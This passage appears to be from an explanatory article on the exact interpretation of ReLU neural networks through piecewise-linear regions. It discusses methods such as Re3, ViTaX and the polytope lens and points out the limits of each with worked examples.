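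The worked network with two hidden units gives an example of such an explanation. For the input (0.5, 0.2), the scores y₁ and y₂ are 0.7 and 0.8, so the network chooses class 2. Throughout the right quarter of the square, y₁ − y₂ = 2x₂ − 0.5. Therefore x₁ does not affect the choice there, and the network would choose class 1 if x₂ rose from 0.2 to above 0.25.

The methods OpenBox (Chu et al., 2018) and TropEx (Trimmel et al., 2021) recover these linear formulas from a trained network. Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping* that both struggle with the huge number of regions in larger networks. Their method, Re3, computes the formula only for the region that contains a given input, which takes little more computation than running the network once.

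The rows of M are the gradients of the scores, which standard software can compute for any network. The geometry adds the region's walls, which show how far the weights apply.

Barua and colleagues compared Re3 with two popular methods that only approximate a network's behaviour. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of an input, and SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs with a formula from game theory. Both usually rely on random samples, so their results can change from run to run. The researchers ran each method on a spam filter with 57 inputs, using 50 random seeds, and compared the resulting rankings of the inputs. The average rank correlation was 0.094 for LIME, 0.508 for SHAP and 1.000 for Re3, where 1 means identical rankings. Re3 was bound to get a perfect score because it uses no random samples. The test also repeats the same inputs, so it does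 not show whether similar inputs get similar weights.

Re3's weights are exact for the scores but not for the probabilities that softmax computes from them. Barua and colleagues calculate the contributions to a probability from the slope of softmax, which changes with the scores. Calculating the new scores and then applying softmax gives the exact effect of a change in the input.

### How far the weights hold

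Barua and colleagues also measured how much an input can change before it leaves its region. They used the Iris dataset, which has four measurements for each flower, and held out 30 flowers for testing. The share of test flowers more than 0.5 from the nearest wall was 26.7% in a network with one hidden layer, 23.3% with two and 6.7% (two of the 30) with three. The inputs were standardised, so 0.5 is half a standard deviation.

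Even these figures may be too high, because the distance formula is wrong for units beyond the first layer. It divides the value entering a unit by the size of that unit's own weights, which gives a distance in the space of the previous layer's outputs. Suppose the first unit computes h = ReLU(10x) and the second computes ReLU(h − 1). At x = 0.2, the formula gives a distance of 0.2 to the nearest switch, where the first unit turns off. But the second unit turns off at x = 0.1, which is 0.1 away. Dividing by the combined weights from the input to the unit would correct the error.

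Two points on opposite sides of a wall can also get very different weights, however close they are. In the worked network, (0.31, 0.3) lies in the right quarter, where the weights in y₁ − y₂ are 0 for the first input and 2 for the second. The point (0.29, 0.3) lies in the top quarter, where both weights are 1. From the first point to the second, the first input goes from irrelevant to as important as the second input, although y₁ − y₂ only falls from 0.10 to 0.09.

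The weights on one side of a wall faithfully describe how the network responds there, and averaging them with the weights on the other side would hide the difference. But someone who sees only one set would get a poor idea of how the network treats similar inputs, so an explanation near a wall should include both.

### Asking "why" and "why not"

Woods and colleagues turn regions into answers to two kinds of question. To explain why the network chose a class, their program writes down the inequalities for the input's region and adds the condition that the chosen class has the highest score. It then removes every inequality that the others already imply. To explain why the network did not choose a rival class, it works as follows:

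1. Check whether the rival could win anywhere in the same region. If so, the explanation is the inequality between the two scores.
2. If not, change the activation pattern by one unit, then by two, and so on, until the rival can win somewhere in the new region.
3. Give the inequalities of the changed units as the explanation.

For the input (0.5, 0.2), the "why not class 1" answer is that x₂ is not above 0.25. For (−0.7, 0.2), both hidden units are off, and class 1 cannot win anywhere in that quarter. Turning on the first unit leads to the top quarter, where class 1 can win, so the program would output that x₁ + x₂ is not above 0. This answer is incomplete, because class 1 wins in the top quarter only if x₁ + x₂ is above 0.5. At (−0.1, 0.3), for example, the first unit is on but the network still assigns class 2. A complete answer would also include the inequality between the scores in the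 top quarter.

The "why" answers have the opposite fault, because they can include conditions that make no difference to the decision. For (0.5, 0.2), the list includes x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, but class 2 also wins everywhere on the other side of that wall. Woods and colleagues call their lists minimally complete, but the lists are minimal only as descriptions of a region.

The search for a rival can also be slow. A network with 300 units has 300 patterns that differ from the current one by one unit, 44,850 that differ by two, and about 4.5 million that differ by three. Many of these patterns never occur, but the search has to solve a linear program to rule each one out. Woods and colleagues expect the search to end quickly in practice, though they report no experiments. It finds the region with the fewest changed units, but a different region might require a smaller change to the input.

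The length of these explanations depends mainly on the number of inputs. Woods and colleagues' statement that it grows with the number of units applies mainly to the list before the program removes redundant inequalities. Gaines and Bi's result suggests that about ten inequalities per region would remain, on average, for an ACAS Xu network, or two per input. An engineer could read ten inequalities about distances, angles and speeds. For an image with 784 pixels, the same limit of two per input gives 1,568 inequalities with 784 weights each, or more than 1.2 million numbers. Woods and colleagues describe their explanations as "arguably not very satisfying".

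### A mountain car and a power grid

Control networks are the most promising case, because many have only a few inputs, each with a clear meaning. In 2024, Logemann and Veith converted two such networks into exact decision trees (*Analyzing Exact Output Regions of Reinforcement Learning Policy Neural Networks*). Each branch of a tree tests whether one unit is on, and each leaf holds the linear formula for one region. Their program removes branches that no input can reach.

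In their simpler example, a network drives a simulated car out of a valley. The network receives the car's position and speed and chooses the force to apply, so a single three-dimensional plot can show everything it does. The plot is a surface made of flat pieces, one for each region. Logemann and Veith drew a simulated drive on the surface. The drive starts on a low piece, crosses a steep one and ends on the higher ones, where the car reaches its goal. This picture is faithful, fairly brief and good for answering "what if" questions, since a reader can look up what the network would do at any other position and speed.

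For networks with more inputs, they draw a graph with a dot for each region and a line between neighbours. They also measure how much the formulas of neighbouring regions differ, to find where the controller's behaviour changes abruptly. But their measure ignores the sign of the similarity between the two sets of weights, so for a network that computes |x|, it would rate the formulas −x and x as identical, although the response reverses at zero.

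The other network controls a solar installation in a simulated power grid. It receives the voltages at ten points in the grid, called buses, and sets two outputs: active power, which does useful work, and reactive power, which helps control the voltage. The tree has only two leaves, and almost all the simulated data falls in one of them. Two formulas, one for each output, with ten weights each, therefore describe nearly everything the network did.

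In the formula for reactive power, the largest weights are 0.019 for bus 5 and 0.018 for buses 2 and 11. Logemann and Veith conclude that the network learned to recognise bus 5 as its own, because a standard simple controller uses the voltage at its own bus. The evidence for this is weak:

- Bus 5 leads by only 0.001.
- The ten voltages rise and fall almost together, so quite different weights could produce nearly the same outputs.
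- The largest weight for active power belongs to bus 9, while bus 5 has a weight of −0.005.
- The plot of the network's outputs labels the controlled installation as bus 4, which has a weight of −0.010 for reactive power.

The weights are exact, but they do not establish what the network learned. Someone could test the claim by changing the voltages one at a time and checking whether the network controls the grid just as well when given only the voltage at bus 5.

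### Changes that make no difference

A single region's weights cannot describe changes that cross its boundaries, but a reachable set can cover many regions at once. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) uses reachable sets to answer "even if" questions. For example, a user of a traffic-sign classifier might worry that it will mistake a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign. The paper's program, ViTaX, looks for pixels that could change without causing that mistake.

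1. Rank the pixels by how strongly each affects the score of the feared class.
2. Take a number of pixels from the top of the ranking and let each vary by up to a fixed amount ε.
3. Compute bounds on the scores over all these changes, and check that the lowest score of the correct class is above the highest score of the feared class.
4. Repeat with more or fewer pixels to find the largest number that passes.

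In one example, the digit is a 4 and the wrong answer of concern is a 9. ViTaX marks pixels near the top, where an extra stroke would close the loop. For a sign that means "straight ahead", it marks the side of the arrow where the head of a left or right arrow would be. These results suggest that groups of pixels can form a recognisable feature even though single pixels mean little.

Wang and colleagues tested ViTaX on 100 correctly classified images from each dataset. They compared it with VeriX, another method with formal guarantees, and with versions of LIME and Anchors they adapted to the task. Anchors searches for inputs that are enough to determine a prediction with high probability.

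| Method | Features, digits | Time, digits | Features, traffic signs | Time, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViTaX | 121 | 12 s | 31 | 47 s |
| VeriX | 472 | 700 s | 765 | 1,536 s |
| LIME, adapted | 44 | 3 s | 47 | 5 s |
| Anchors, adapted | 42 | 4 s | 75 | 9 s |

Wang and colleagues treat fewer features as better, but VeriX and ViTaX count different things. VeriX selects pixels that are enough to keep the decision unchanged, whereas ViTaX selects pixels that can change without leading to the feared answer. A small ViTaX set can therefore mean that the network is fragile, or that the program could not prove anything about a larger set.

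Wang and colleagues compared exact and approximate calculations on a smaller digit classifier. Exact sets gave an average of 130 pixels in 31 seconds, while an over-approximation gave 111 in 2 seconds. They suggest that the approximation may lead to a smaller, more critical set. A simpler interpretation is that the approximation failed to prove the extra pixels harmless. Most of their results use approximations, so the same failure could affect other images.

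ViTaX also loses information when it reduces the set of scores to a separate interval for each class. Suppose the correct class scores between 0 and 2 and the feared class always scores 1 less. The correct class always scores higher, but the check fails because the two intervals, 0 to 2 and −1 to 1, overlap. A check that bounded the difference between the scores would pass.

Reachable sets can also show which inputs matter when a region's weights do not. Kopetzki and Günnemann (2020), in *Reachable Sets of Classifiers and Regression Models*, proposed using approximate sets to rank inputs by influence. They considered exact sets infeasible even for tiny networks, although other researchers were computing them for ACAS Xu in the same year. In the worked network, every weight is zero at the input (−0.7, 0.2). But if x₁ varies from −1 to 1 while x₂ stays at 0.2, the first score ranges from 0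 to 1.2. If x₂ varies instead while x₁ stays at −0.7, the score ranges only from 0 to 0.3. From this input, changing x₁ alone can therefore raise the score more than changing x₂ alone.

### A table of formulas

Another objection is that a list of thousands of formulas does not give a reason for the network's decisions. Barua and colleagues' spam filter with three hidden layers has only 28 hidden units, but its training emails fell into 1,981 regions. The test emails fell into 507 regions, and 235 of those contained no training email. Someone who had studied every formula the network used on the training emails would still have met new ones almost immediately in the test emails.

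One reply is that a person who asks about one decision needs only one formula. That formula can answer questions about a particular email, but not about how the filter behaves in general.

A program can also merge neighbouring regions without losing information if they share a formula and together form a convex shape. It can also merge all the regions in which the network makes the same choice, which gives the preimage of that choice. The preimage shows exactly which inputs lead to the choice, but no longer shows how the scores depend on the inputs.

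Simplifying the shapes loses more. Logemann and Veith replace each region with the largest box that fits inside it, because a box can be described by one range for each input. In their two-dimensional illustration, the box covers 59.4% of the region. The share can be much lower with more inputs. The largest box inside the diamond |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1 covers half its area, but in the five-input version of the shape, the largest box covers less than 4% of the volume. A box around the region would include inputs to which the formula does not apply.

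Networks that process images pose a further problem, because a single pixel means little on its own. Barua and colleagues applied Re3 to 128 features computed by the convolutional part of a network instead of to the raw pixels. On MNIST, this reduced the number of occupied regions from nearly one per image to between a third and two thirds as many. The formulas also became shorter, but they referred to 128 unnamed learned features, and a reader would need a separate explanation of each one.

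### Different mechanisms behind the same picture

None of the pictures can fully identify a network's mechanism. Doubling a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias doubles its output, since ReLU(2z) = 2 ReLU(z), and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change. In the worked network, h₁ becomes ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂) and y₁ becomes h₁/2. The values of h₁ are different, but the unit switches along the same diagonal and the network's outputs are the same, so the output set, preimages, decision boundary and linear regions don't change.

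A defender could fairly answer that this is the same mechanism on a different scale, like a length in feet instead of metres. But networks can differ in more important ways and still produce the same pictures. For x between −1 and 1, both of these compute |x|:

- network A: ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)
- network B: 2 ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1) + 1

Both networks have two linear regions that meet at zero. In network A, each unit is active on one side of zero. In network B, the unit ReLU(x + 1) is active for every x above −1, and ReLU(x) corrects the output for positive x. With ReLU(x) removed, network A outputs 0 for positive x and network B outputs −x.

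Labelling the regions with their activation patterns would distinguish these two networks but would not reveal a change of scale. The pictures contain some information about the mechanism, since attacks can recover weights from bends in the decision boundary. But researchers need to look inside the network or change it to find out what each unit contributes.

### Regions as units of meaning

Another approach applies the geometry to the hidden layers. Researchers often look for meaning there in single units or in directions (fixed combinations of units), but both can be misleading. One unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both dog noses and metal poles. The meaning of a direction can also change with scale, because larger activations in one layer can switch units on or off in later layers. For example, scaling up the activations for a picture of a cougar made the network classify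 it as a cheetah.

In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed treating groups of neighbouring linear regions as the units of meaning. These regions divide the space of a hidden layer's activations, and the boundaries between them are where units in that layer or later ones switch. Inside a region, the rest of the network is a single linear map, so moving in a given direction has the same effect throughout. Neighbouring regions usually differ in the state of only one unit, so their maps should be similar.

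Three predictions were tested on InceptionV1 and on versions of GPT-2, an early language model. GPT-2 uses a smooth activation function, so it has no exact linear regions, and its activation patterns record only which values are positive.

One prediction was that groups of nearby regions would each have a single meaning. Black and colleagues grouped similar activations and found that most groups had one, such as a type of animal or strings of DNA. Grouping by activation pattern alone also produced meaningful groups. But nearby activations tend to have similar meanings in any fairly smooth network, so these results are weak evidence that the regions matter. Most of the 64 directions they extracted from one layer of GPT-2 also had a single meaning.

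They also predicted more region boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. To test this, they measured the density of boundaries by counting the units that differed between two images' activation patterns and dividing by the distance between the activations. In the trained network, the density was higher for images of different classes, and the difference grew towards the output. The effect was statistically clear but small. In an untrained network, images of the same class did not have a lower density.

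The rescaling argument is a problem for this measure. Doubling the scale of one unit in a layer stretches the activation space in one direction. This changes the distances between activations but not the activation patterns, so the measured density changes even though the network behaves the same.

The third prediction was that, as an activation is scaled up or down, the network's answer would change where boundaries are dense. The results only partly supported it. Boundaries were densest about halfway between the original activation and zero. When Black and colleagues scaled activations up, the answer often changed where boundaries were few.

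They were unsure whether the approach's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, and had not yet managed to use it to break a network down into features that a person could understand one at a time. They suggested combining it with a search for a larger set of directions, only a few of which are active at once. Much of the later work in interpretability has searched for such directions without using polytopes, often with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from these directions.

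In 2026, Barua and colleagues checked which flower species fell in each linear region of their Iris networks. In the network with two hidden layers, nine of the ten test flowers in the largest region were virginica. In the network with three, one region held five flowers, and only three of them belonged to the same species. These regions divide the input space, not a hidden layer. Also, 30 flowers are too few to show whether regions generally correspond to categories that people recognise.
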